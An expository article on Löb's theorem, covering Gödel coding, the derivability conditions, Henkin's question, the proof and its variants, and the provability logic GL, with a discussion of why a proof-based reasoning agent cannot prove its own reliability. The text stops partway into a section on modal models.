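# Löb's theorem and the limits of what a proof-based reasoner can trust about itself

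## Proof, truth and the agent that acts only on what it can prove

Löb's theorem, which the German mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about when a system of axioms can prove a sentence of the form "if this system proves p, then p is true". Logicians value it as a close relative of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. It also matters in the study of idealised reasoning machines, because a machine that draws conclusions by proof needs sentences of this form to reason about its own conclusions. The background, which comes mostly from Gödel's work, covers what a proof is, how a statement about proofs can be a statement about numbers, and how provable differs from true.

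### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is a theorem of the system. Checking a proof takes no insight, because an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes this condition in its definition of a formal system.

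Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A machine can list all the proofs of a system one after another and will eventually reach a proof of p if there is one, but if there is none, it may run forever. Zach (2025), in *Incompleteness and Computability*, shows that even for a very weak system of arithmetic, no procedure correctly decides for every p whether the system proves p.

The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, addition and multiplication, and a prime mark for "the next number after". A few basic axioms fix how these behave. The two for addition are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. PA also has induction: if zero has a property, and the number after any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many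 axioms, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

In this language 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0″, so "1 + 1 = 2" becomes 0′ + 0′ = 0″. The proof is short:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second addition axiom.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, by putting line 2 into line 1.

Let T be PA, or any system that extends PA by axioms that a program can recognise.

### Provability as a sentence of arithmetic

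PA's language has terms for numbers but not for proofs, so Gödel assigned code numbers to formulas and proofs. Suppose 0, ′, + and = get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sentence 0′ + 0′ = 0″ then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 2. Using these numbers as exponents of successive primes turns the sequence into the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5³ × 7¹ × 11² × … × 23², and factorising that number recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded the same way. The details of the scheme hardly matter as long as a machine can convert formulas to codes and back.

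Since a machine can check proofs, "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a computable relation between two numbers. T can express every computable relation and settle each particular case by calculation. Adding "there is a number x such that" to the front and replacing y with the code of p gives a sentence of arithmetic, usually abbreviated □p, that is true exactly when T has a proof of p. This is the same general kind of claim as "there is a number whose square is 49", but vastly longer, because it has to contain what Yudkowsky (2020), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, calls a huge "recipe" for the whole system, including its axioms and rules. The notation can mislead, because □p contains the numeral for p's code rather than the sentence p itself, as the lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* point out.

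A sentence p, its truth, a proof of it and a proof that it is provable are easy to confuse. In the post that introduced *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky recalls that he first learned to keep such things rigorously apart while studying mathematical logic. Take p to be 1 + 1 = 2. The sentence is a string of nine symbols. Its truth is a fact about numbers, and would hold even if nobody had ever written down an axiom. A proof of p is the three-line list above. A proof that p is provable is a much longer list that ends in □p. It shows that the code of those three lines, a gigantic number, stands in the right relation to the code of p. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos 1994) takes this further, using two plus two: it is four, it can be proved that it is four, it can be proved that it can be proved, and so on.

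All four hold for a sum this simple, but in general some can hold without the others. Most of what follows depends on which of them we can justifiably infer from which.

### The three derivability conditions

Proofs about □ rarely go back to the code numbers. They rely on three facts, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves p, then T proves □p.
- **D2.** T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
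- **D3.** T proves □p → □□p.

If T proves p, then T also proves that p is provable in T. T proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q. T also proves that if p is provable in T, then it is provable in T that p is provable.

The first condition, D1, is plausible because a proof is a finite object. If T has a proof of p, that proof has some code number n, and T can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of p. T can then conclude that some number codes a proof of p. The second holds because a proof of p → q followed by a proof of p becomes a proof of q when q is added as the last line. The corresponding operation on code numbers is simple enough for T to prove that it always works. The third holds because the argument for D1 is itself reasoning about finite objects, which T can carry out. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates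 that writing this out in full takes about a dozen pages. Gödel promised the details in a later paper, but Zach remarks that he never got around to it, since everyone who understood the argument believed it could be done. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first, clumsier set of conditions in 1939, and Löb reduced them to these three in the paper that contains his theorem.

By D1, if T proves p, then T also proves □p. It does not follow that T proves the sentence p → □p, "if p is true, then p is provable". That sentence is false whenever p is true but has no proof in T, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem such p exist if T is consistent. D3 looks similar to D1, but it is an implication that T itself proves, and it starts from □p rather than p.

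The conditions do not uniquely define provability either. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* has students show that the formula for "x is the code of a sentence" meets all three, though it has nothing to do with proof. A formula can also be true of exactly the provable sentences and still be unsuitable. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser devised one that amounts to "there is a proof of p, and no refutation of p with a smaller code". If T is consistent, this is true of exactly the sentences that T proves. Yet T can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense, which it cannot do for ordinary provability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. So the way □p describes proofs matters, as well as which sentences it is true of.

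### Consistent systems that prove falsehoods

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language. A system is therefore consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence in its language that it does not prove.

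Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. T is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, because it cannot prove a false statement such as 0 = 1. On the ordinary mathematical view, PA is sound because its axioms, including every instance of induction, are true of the numbers, and its rules preserve truth.

A consistent system need not be sound. For example, adding the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA gives a system, PA⁺, that is consistent but not sound. It is not sound because the new axiom is false. If PA⁺ were inconsistent, PA would prove the negation of the new axiom, and so would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this strength.

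PA⁺ proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. It also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof. These theorems don't produce a contradiction, because no finite set of particular cases refutes the claim that some number does. Since PA⁺ contains all the axioms of PA, it also proves that PA⁺ is inconsistent, although it is consistent. The converse of D1 therefore fails for PA⁺, which proves that it has a proof of ⊥ but has none. The converse holds for PA, because if PA proves □p, then □p is true, so PA has a proof of p.

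A reasoner that used PA⁺ would therefore never contradict itself and would still be wrong about its own reasoning.

### Sentences about their own provability

The last tool is a way of building sentences that refer, in effect, to themselves. The fixed-point lemma, or diagonal lemma, states that for any formula B(x) with one free variable there is a sentence A such that

T proves A ↔ B(⌜A⌝),

where ⌜A⌝ is the numeral for the code of A. Whatever property of sentences B expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property.

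W. V. Quine found a version of the trick in English, which Zach uses to explain the proof. Adapted to provability, it starts from the phrase "yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation". Now put the phrase, in quotation marks, in front of itself:

"Yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation" yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation.

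The resulting sentence refers to itself without using the phrase "this sentence". It describes a procedure for constructing a sentence and attributes unprovability to the procedure's output, which is the very sentence that describes it.

Arithmetic can use substitution in place of quotation. The diagonalisation of a formula is the result of substituting the formula's own code for its free variable. Given B, let E(x) be the formula "the diagonalisation of the formula with code x has property B", and let A be the diagonalisation of E. Then A is the claim that the diagonalisation of E, which is A itself, has property B. These steps only involve computation with code numbers, so T proves that A is equivalent to the claim that A has property B.

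If B is "is not provable", the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent T does not prove G. If B is "is provable", the lemma gives a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. The same argument doesn't settle whether T proves H, because if T proves H, it also proves □H, and the two don't conflict. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether H is provable, and Löb found his theorem while answering that question.

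The lemma provides an equivalence in truth value between A and B(⌜A⌝) that T can prove, but it doesn't establish that the two have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about the common description of G as "saying of itself" that it is unprovable. The proofs use only the equivalence.

### The provability-based agent

A provability-based agent treats a statement as true, and acts on it, only when its system T proves it. For example, an agent that controls a valve goes through the proofs of T in order, looking for a proof of "if the agent opens the valve, the tank does not overflow". If it finds one, it opens the valve. Otherwise the valve stays shut.

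T can prove the sentence about the tank only if the agent's surroundings have a mathematical description, and the usual choice is to model the world as a computer program. T can describe how any program runs. The agent is also a program, so "the agent opens the valve" and "the agent finds a proof that it should" are both sentences of arithmetic. T therefore has theorems about the agent's own search and choice, without anyone having to add self-reference to the model.

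The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, cites Löb's theorem in many of its papers. MIRI's *New report*, which announces an introduction to the subject by Patrick LaVictoire, explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". The main reason for studying an agent as artificial as one whose beliefs are theorems is that the consequences of this self-reference can be worked out exactly and proved. If an agent with unlimited time and perfect logic cannot reach a conclusion, a faster processor will not help.

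The idealisation leaves out a great deal. The agent has no degrees of belief, so it cannot act on a statement that is overwhelmingly likely but unproved. In the simplest versions it also has unlimited time, and its search for a nonexistent proof may never end, but there are versions of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit. One may also object that neither people nor existing AI systems get their beliefs by deduction from axioms. Programs that improve their own code do not wait for proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own codebases and favour changes that score well on software engineering benchmarks. They find that a good score is an imperfect guide to how well an agent's later self-modifications will turn out. A theorem about provability-based agents does not carry over to systems like these without further argument.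 It does identify a difficulty for an agent whose reasoning is otherwise flawless.

Suppose the agent reasons in PA. If PA is sound, everything the agent acts on is true. People have reasons to believe that PA is sound; Yudkowsky attributes this belief to "scientific induction", since what PA proves has so far always turned out to be true. But the agent can't use this evidence, because it may rely on a statement, including one about its own reliability, only after proving it. Nor can it write "everything T proves is true" as one sentence, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. It can write the claim only for one statement p at a time, as □p → p ("if T proves p, then p is true"), which logicians call reflection for p. When p is 1 + 1 = 2, the agent can prove □p → p trivially, since it can prove p. Reflection would be more useful when the agent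 has no proof of p yet and has to determine whether it could trust one that it found later, or that another machine found in the same system.

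## What Löb's theorem says and how it is proved

### Henkin's question

In June 1952 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a query from the American logician Leon Henkin about a formula with code number q that expresses that the formula with code number q is provable. This is the sentence H of the previous section, for which T proves H ↔ □H. Henkin asked whether T proves H or H is independent of T, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it.

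Henkin did not ask whether T might refute H, and Halbach and Visser suggest a reason in *The Henkin Sentence*. If T refuted H, it would also prove ¬□H, and therefore its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

The other two answers are harder to choose between, because neither leads to an obvious contradiction. In this respect H resembles "this sentence is true", which we can call true or false without contradicting ourselves.

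Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) for this purpose as long as T proves P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem of T. Write Prov(x) for the standard formula, "some number codes a proof of the formula with code x". Kreisel's footnotes mention two simple alternatives, which Henkin himself had suggested:

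- P(x) is "x = t or Prov(x)", where t is a term for the code of the sentence "t = t or Prov(t)". Putting t for x gives that very sentence. T proves it, because t = t is trivial.
- P(x) is "x ≠ t and Prov(x)", where t is now a term for the code of "t ≠ t and Prov(t)". Putting t for x again gives the sentence that t codes. T refutes it, because t ≠ t is absurd.

Both formulas pass Kreisel's test. The extra clause could only make a difference for the sentence with code t, and that sentence is a theorem in one case and refutable in the other. So one "Henkin sentence" is provable and another is refutable.

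In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "x is provable or x equals t" is a different proposition from "x is provable", even if the two are true of the same sentences. Kreisel's methods did not settle the question for the standard formula.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed in four pages that Henkin's sentence is provable. He listed conditions that the standard provability formula satisfies and showed that they settle the question, without trying to define what it is for a formula to express provability. Halbach and Visser point out that he therefore had less to show than Kreisel, who had to convince readers that his odd formulas really did express provability. Some formulas unrelated to proof also satisfy Löb's conditions, but this does no harm provided that every formula that does express provability satisfies them.

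The formula "x ≠ t and Prov(x)" violates condition D2. Let R be the refutable sentence with code t. T proves ⊥ → R, since anything follows from a falsehood. If D2 held for this formula, T would prove "if ⊥ is provable, so is R". But T refutes the claim that R is provable in this sense, so T would prove that ⊥ is unprovable, and hence that T is consistent.

Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. Löb acknowledges in a footnote that the referee suggested the more general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been that referee. Kreisel changed his mind about what counts as a sensible provability predicate. According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026), he came to require that the surrounding theory be able to verify conditions like Löb's.

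### The rule and the law

Löb's theorem has two forms:

- **Löb's rule.** If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.
- **Löb's law.** T proves □(□p → p) → □p.

T trivially proves □p → p, reflection for p, whenever it proves p. By Löb's rule, T proves it in no other case.

Nobody knows whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who trusts PA will still accept that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

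The rule is a fact about T that we prove from outside T. For each p, the law is a sentence of arithmetic that T itself proves. This sentence translates the rule into the language of T, replacing "T proves" with □ in both places.

### Curry's paradox and Santa Claus

The idea of the proof comes from a paradox. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is what S means. Since we are supposing that S is true, he exists. This shows only that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. But this is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

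Löb gives this argument at the end of his paper, with an arbitrary sentence A in place of Santa Claus, and again thanks the referee. Logicians call it Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who described a version in 1942. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), it doesn't use negation, so, as Löb remarks, it can be used to test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no negation symbol.

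The paradox does not arise in T because, by Tarski's theorem, T cannot express S. But T can express provability, so let S instead be the sentence "If S is provable, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that S is provable in T. Then T proves that if S is provable, Santa Claus exists. T also proves that S is provable, because it can check the proof. So T proves that Santa Claus exists.

At this point, Curry's argument would have concluded that Santa Claus exists. Here we have only that T proves he exists, and to conclude that he does exist we need the premise "if T proves that Santa Claus exists, then he does". The argument can be completed inside T only if T can prove this premise, in which case T proves that Santa Claus exists.

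### The proof, line by line

Suppose T proves □p → p. Applying the fixed-point lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then p" gives a sentence ψ that corresponds to S. Every line below is a theorem of T.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → p), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□ψ → p) → (□□ψ → □p), by D2.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), from lines 4 and 5.
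7. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
8. □ψ → □p, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □p → p, the hypothesis.
10. □ψ → p, from lines 8 and 9.
11. ψ, from line 10 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
12. □ψ, from line 11 by D1.
13. p, from lines 10 and 12.

Lines 1 to 8 are valid for any sentence p, even one that is false or unprovable. They carry out inside T the part of the Santa Claus argument that ends with "T proves that Santa Claus exists". The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9. D1 applies only to theorems of T, so line 12 relies on ψ being a theorem, which it is only because T proves line 9.

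Löb's own proof has the same structure. He first observes that if ψ is a theorem, so is p, and then formalises this observation to get line 8. His paper lists five conditions rather than three, but he uses two of them only to establish D3.

Halbach and Visser derive the law from the rule. Let L be the law, □(□p → p) → □p. Reason in T, and suppose both □L and □(□p → p). By D3, □(□p → p) gives □□(□p → p), which D2 combines with □L to give □□p. D2 also turns □(□p → p) into □□p → □p, so we have □p. Thus T proves □L → L, and by Löb's rule T proves L.

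Conversely, the law implies the rule. If T proves □p → p, then by D1 it proves □(□p → p), by the law it proves □p, and by the hypothesis it proves p. The logician Dick de Jongh noticed that the law can also replace D3. Let q be the sentence "p, and p is provable". Given □p, D1 and D2 yield □(□q → q). The law then gives □q, and the second half of q gives □□p.

### Henkin's sentence is provable

Löb's rule settles Henkin's question. T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the rule it proves H. The same argument works for every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability, however the sentence was constructed. Since T proves all of these sentences, it also proves that each is equivalent to 0 = 0.

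A similar argument applies to a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own decidability, that is, to "T either proves or refutes this sentence". T proves that if the sentence is provable in T, then it is decidable and therefore holds. This is reflection for the sentence, so T proves the sentence by Löb's rule. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) includes this example and also warns against inferring "true" from "provable" without further information about T.

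A Henkin sentence can be false if the system is unsound. For example, the system PA⁺ adds to PA the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". PA⁺ proves this axiom, so by D1 it also proves that the axiom is provable in PA⁺. It therefore proves that the axiom is equivalent to its own provability, which makes the axiom a Henkin sentence for PA⁺. The axiom is provable in PA⁺, as Löb's theorem requires, but it is false.

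### Gödel's second theorem, and a proof in the other direction

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's rule when p is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent. By the rule, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves ⊥. So no consistent T proves its own consistency.

The same substitution in Löb's law gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥. T therefore proves the theorem about itself, namely that if T is consistent, then T does not prove its own consistency. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) derives this formalised version in the same way.

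Gödel had seen part of the connection long before Löb. Halbach and Visser recount that in a 1933 paper he remarked that the principle "if p is provable, then p" cannot be provable in general when "provable" means provable in one fixed system containing arithmetic, because the instance for 0 ≠ 0 (the case p = ⊥) would give a proof of consistency. Löb's theorem shows that the instance for p is unprovable in T whenever T does not prove p.

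One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Logicians usually credit this second proof to the American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke. It establishes the contrapositive of Löb's rule: if T does not prove p, then T does not prove □p → p.

Suppose T does not prove p, and add ¬p to T as an axiom. The new system, T + ¬p, is consistent, because if it proved a contradiction, T would prove that ¬p leads to a contradiction, and hence would prove p. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬p does not prove its own consistency.

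But this reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that T + ¬p is consistent exactly when T does not prove p, which is written ¬□p. Therefore T + ¬p does not prove ¬□p. So T does not prove ¬p → ¬□p, or its contrapositive, □p → p.

The proof would be circular if we could prove Gödel's theorem only by using Löb's. But Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, proves Gödel's theorem directly from the sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. He uses the three conditions to derive □G → □⊥. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, then G, then □G by D1, and so a contradiction. The thirteen-line proof of Löb's theorem above generalises this argument by replacing ⊥ with an arbitrary sentence p. When p is ⊥, the fixed point ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥) is ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, so ψ is Gödel's sentence.

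Kripke's argument explains why T cannot prove □p → p when p is unprovable in T. If T proved □p → p, then T + ¬p would prove that T does not prove p. This amounts to proving that T + ¬p is consistent, which T + ¬p cannot do. The line-by-line proof has the advantage of showing how to construct a proof of p from a proof of □p → p.

### The puzzle of the true unprovable statements

Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* comes with a puzzle that appears to derive an absurd conclusion from the theorem. The puzzle uses the deduction theorem, a standard result of logic, which says that if T together with an extra assumption A proves B, then T alone proves A → B.

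1. By Löb's theorem, □p → p lets us prove p.
2. By the deduction theorem, T proves (□p → p) → p.
3. Suppose T does not prove p. Then □p is false, and an implication with a false antecedent is true, so □p → p is true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, p is true.

So every unprovable statement is true. If T is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, and therefore 0 = 1.

The mistake is in step 2. Löb's rule applies when T proves □p → p, but the deduction theorem needs a derivation of p in U, the system obtained by adding □p → p to T as an axiom. In general U does not prove p, and we can see why by trying to run the thirteen lines in U.

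If □ still means provability in T, lines 1 to 11 are still valid in U, and U proves ψ. Line 12 fails because D1 would give □ψ if ψ were a theorem of T, but we have derived ψ only with the extra axiom.

Reading □ as provability in U throughout does not repair this. D1 then applies to ψ, but line 9 becomes "if U proves p, then p is true", which is not an axiom of U. U's extra axiom concerns only proofs in T, and U may prove more than T does.

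The case p = ⊥ shows the gap. Here U is T plus the axiom "T is consistent". To derive ⊥ from Löb's rule for U, we would need U to prove its own consistency, but the axiom states only that T is consistent. A sound T also could not prove the formula in step 2, because for p = ⊥ this formula is equivalent to □⊥, the claim that T is inconsistent.

As with D1 and the sentence p → □p, a rule that takes theorems to theorems does not in general correspond to a provable implication between the sentences themselves. Löb's law is the implication that T does prove, and both its hypothesis and its conclusion begin with □.

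### Which properties of provability the proof needs

The thirteen lines use only the three derivability conditions, ordinary propositional logic and one fixed point. They don't refer to axioms, proofs or code numbers, so Löb's theorem applies to anything else that behaves in the same way. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) makes this point about logics of knowledge. If □ means "the agent knows that" and the conditions hold, the theorem holds for knowledge too. In *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, □p means "p is true in every model of a certain kind", where a model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. The three conditions again suffice, and they unify incompleteness theorems that other logicians had proved separately for particular classes of models.

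If the conditions fail, Henkin's question can have a different answer. Solomon Feferman devised a provability formula that picks out the provable sentences but describes proofs in an unusual way. This formula has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of which are provably equivalent. Halbach and Visser suggest that the robustness of Löb's answer for ordinary provability may be the exception among questions of this kind.

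The conditions can also fail when the system is too weak. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that D3 may not hold in Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction. With some adjustment, Gödel's second theorem can be proved from fewer conditions than Löb's proof uses. The same paper reports that D1 and D2 are enough for a slightly modified consistency statement. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, describes a result of Robert Jeroslow that drops D2 instead but requires a somewhat stronger form of D3.

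Oberhoff also avoids the many pages of coding that a full proof of D2 and D3 usually takes. He designs a new provability formula for which the conditions are easy to check. Under this formula, a proof is a list in which each item is provable in the ordinary sense, follows from earlier items by modus ponens, or has the form □A for some earlier item A. The formula has to refer to itself, which the usual fixed-point trick allows. D2 holds because we can join a list for A → B to a list for A and add B at the end. D3 holds because we can add □A to the end of a list for A. The extra rule adds no new theorems, since by D1, T already proves □A whenever it proves A.

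Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, work with much less structure still. Their structures consist of an ordering, read as "y is derivable from x", and two operations that stand for "x is provable" and "x is refutable", with no negation or implication. They add an operation for "and" and a condition that plays the role of D2, then assume that for every x there is an element z equal to the refutability of "z and x". An abstract form of Löb's rule follows. In arithmetic, with ¬p for x, their assumption amounts to the existence of a fixed point φ ↔ □(φ → p), and the sentence □ψ from the thirteen lines is such a fixed point.

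They also show that the implication does not reverse, so Löb's theorem does not guarantee self-reference without the surrounding logic. One of their structures satisfies the abstract Löb rule, but no element in it equals its own refutability, so it contains no counterpart of Gödel's sentence. In the standard modal logic of provability, by contrast, Löb's law guarantees a fixed point for every formula in which the variable occurs only inside boxes.

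Another 2026 paper, *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions*, treats Löb's theorem as a procedure that converts a proof of □p → p into a proof of p. It derives this constructive version from a computable form of the fixed-point lemma and a computable way to find proofs of true statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". The conversion program can then be extracted from the derivation. The usual way to show that a program can carry out the conversion is to go through Löb's proof and check that every step is computable.

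Computers have checked much of this material. Lawrence Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify Gödel's second theorem, including the derivability conditions, working in a theory of finite sets equivalent in strength to PA. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalised several variants of Löb's theorem in Agda, a programming language whose type checker verifies proofs. Their versions concern small systems in which a sentence is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type, so they do not replace a proof for PA. The sentence ψ becomes a type that refers to its own source code, like a program that prints itself.

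## Why "provable" amounts to "provably true if proved"

### The equivalence

Löb's law is one half of an equivalence. For every sentence p, T proves

□p ↔ □(□p → p).

The right-to-left half is the law. The left-to-right half is trivial:

1. p → (□p → p), since an implication is true whenever its second part is.
2. □(p → (□p → p)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □p → □(□p → p), from line 2 by D2.

The same holds from outside T. T proves p exactly when T proves □p → p, which means that a sentence is provable exactly when it is provably true if proved.

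This is surprising because □p → p looks easier to prove than p, since a proof of □p → p can assume that p is provable in T. Extra assumptions usually help, but if T can derive p with this one, it can also derive p without it.

T could prove □p → p by proving p, by refuting □p, or by deriving p from the assumption that a proof of p exists. A consistent T can never refute □p, because, as with Henkin's sentence, it would then also prove its own consistency. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, which include the chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, set the formal version, □¬□p → □p, as an exercise. By Löb's theorem, T can derive p from □p only when it can prove p anyway.

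The words "if proved" introduce a supposition and do not refer to time. Proving an arithmetical sentence does not change its truth value. The arrow in □p → p is the ordinary conditional of propositional logic, so the formula is true whenever □p is false.

It does not follow that provable sentences and true sentences are the same, since Gödel's sentence is true but unprovable if T is consistent. The outer box on the right-hand side is essential. Without it, the equivalence would become □p ↔ (□p → p), which is false for every unprovable p because its left side is false and its right side is true.

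If T is sound, the reflection sentence □p → p is true for every p, but T proves it only when p is a theorem of T. So T does not prove every true reflection sentence.

### Six test sentences

Let T be PA, and assume PA is sound. The table applies the equivalence to six sentences. T proves H ↔ □H for Henkin's sentence H, and G ↔ ¬□G for Gödel's sentence G.

| p | Is p true? | Does T prove p? | What □p → p amounts to | Does T prove □p → p? |
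|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes | Yes | A trivial consequence of p | Yes |
| ⊥ | No | No | T is consistent | No |
| H | Yes | Yes | Half of H ↔ □H | Yes |
| G | Yes | No | G itself | No |
| ¬□⊥ (T is consistent) | Yes | No | ¬□⊥ itself | No |
| Goldbach's conjecture | Unknown | Unknown | If T proves the conjecture, it is true | Only if T proves the conjecture |

The answers about p and about □p → p agree in every row, as they must.

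T proves 1 + 1 = 2 directly, and reflection for that sentence then follows trivially. With H the order is reversed, since T first proves reflection for H and then derives H from it by Löb's theorem.

The entry for G follows from the fact that T proves G equivalent to ¬□G. Replacing the second G in □G → G with ¬□G gives □G → ¬□G. A sentence that implies its own negation is false, so this is equivalent to ¬□G, and therefore to G. T can therefore prove reflection for G only if it can prove G.

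The same holds for T's consistency, ¬□⊥. Its reflection statement is □¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥. By the formalised version of Gödel's second theorem, T proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥. T also proves the converse, because an inconsistent system proves everything. So □¬□⊥ and □⊥ are equivalent in T, and the reflection statement reduces to □⊥ → ¬□⊥, which is again equivalent to ¬□⊥.

The two rows match because T proves that G and ¬□⊥ are equivalent. This is an instance of a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If a sentence refers to itself only inside boxes, it is provably equivalent to a sentence with no self-reference, and any two such solutions are provably equivalent to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that algorithms can compute the solution. For "I am not provable", the solution is ¬□⊥. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*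 shows that for a sentence N equivalent to the provability of its own negation, the solution is □⊥, so N amounts to the claim that T is inconsistent. If T is sound, N is false, but T cannot refute it.

Because of this equivalence, showing within PA that any PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be reliable is as hard as proving the conjecture in PA. A mathematician therefore cannot establish reliability first and leave the proof for later.

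### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, a chapter of an open-source textbook, ends by asking students when each of these claims is true:

- **If T proves p, then T proves □p.** This is D1, and it always holds. T proves 1 + 1 = 2, so it also proves that 1 + 1 = 2 is provable.
- **T proves p → □p.** This holds for some unprovable sentences. If p is □⊥, it is an instance of D3. It fails if p is G and T is sound. Since □G is equivalent to ¬G, a proof of G → □G would be a proof of G → ¬G, and so would refute G, which is true.
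- **If T proves □p, then T proves p.** This holds for every p if T is sound, because □p is then true whenever T proves it. It fails for PA⁺ (PA with the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1"), which proves □⊥ but not ⊥.
- **T proves □p → p.** By Löb's theorem, this holds when T proves p and in no other case. It holds for 1 + 1 = 2 and fails for ⊥, provided that T is consistent.

D3, □p → □□p, is the counterpart of D1 inside T. The rule that leads from □p back to p has no such counterpart. The corresponding sentence, □□p → □p, is reflection for □p, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves □p. A sound T does not prove □⊥, so it does not prove this sentence when p is ⊥. PA is therefore closed under the rule but cannot prove that it is.

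A formula that defined truth would satisfy all four claims for every p. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses this to derive a version of Tarski's theorem. Suppose T had a formula W such that, for every p, T proved that W holds of p's code exactly when p. Then W would meet the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem would apply to it. For every p, T would also prove the reflection sentence with W in place of □, so T would prove p.

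### The logic GL

The arguments about □ so far have used only a few general laws, so we can study those laws on their own. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is a system whose formulas contain letters p, q and so on, the usual logical connectives, and □. Its axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic together with all formulas of the forms

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

It has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A.

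We translate a formula of GL into arithmetic by choosing an arithmetical sentence for each letter and reading □ as provability in T. T proves every translation of each axiom, and applying either of the two rules to sentences that T proves gives another sentence that T proves. So if GL proves a formula, T proves every translation of it.

The second axiom first appeared as a law of modal logic, the logic of expressions like "necessarily", in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that paper does not cover arithmetic. The main results about GL date from the 1970s.

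### Worlds with no endless future

Modal logicians evaluate formulas with □ in models made of "worlds". Each world assigns a truth value to every letter, and some worlds are "later" than others, where "later" is only a label for a relation between worlds. The formula □A holds at a world if A holds at every later world. The other connectives work as usual within each world.

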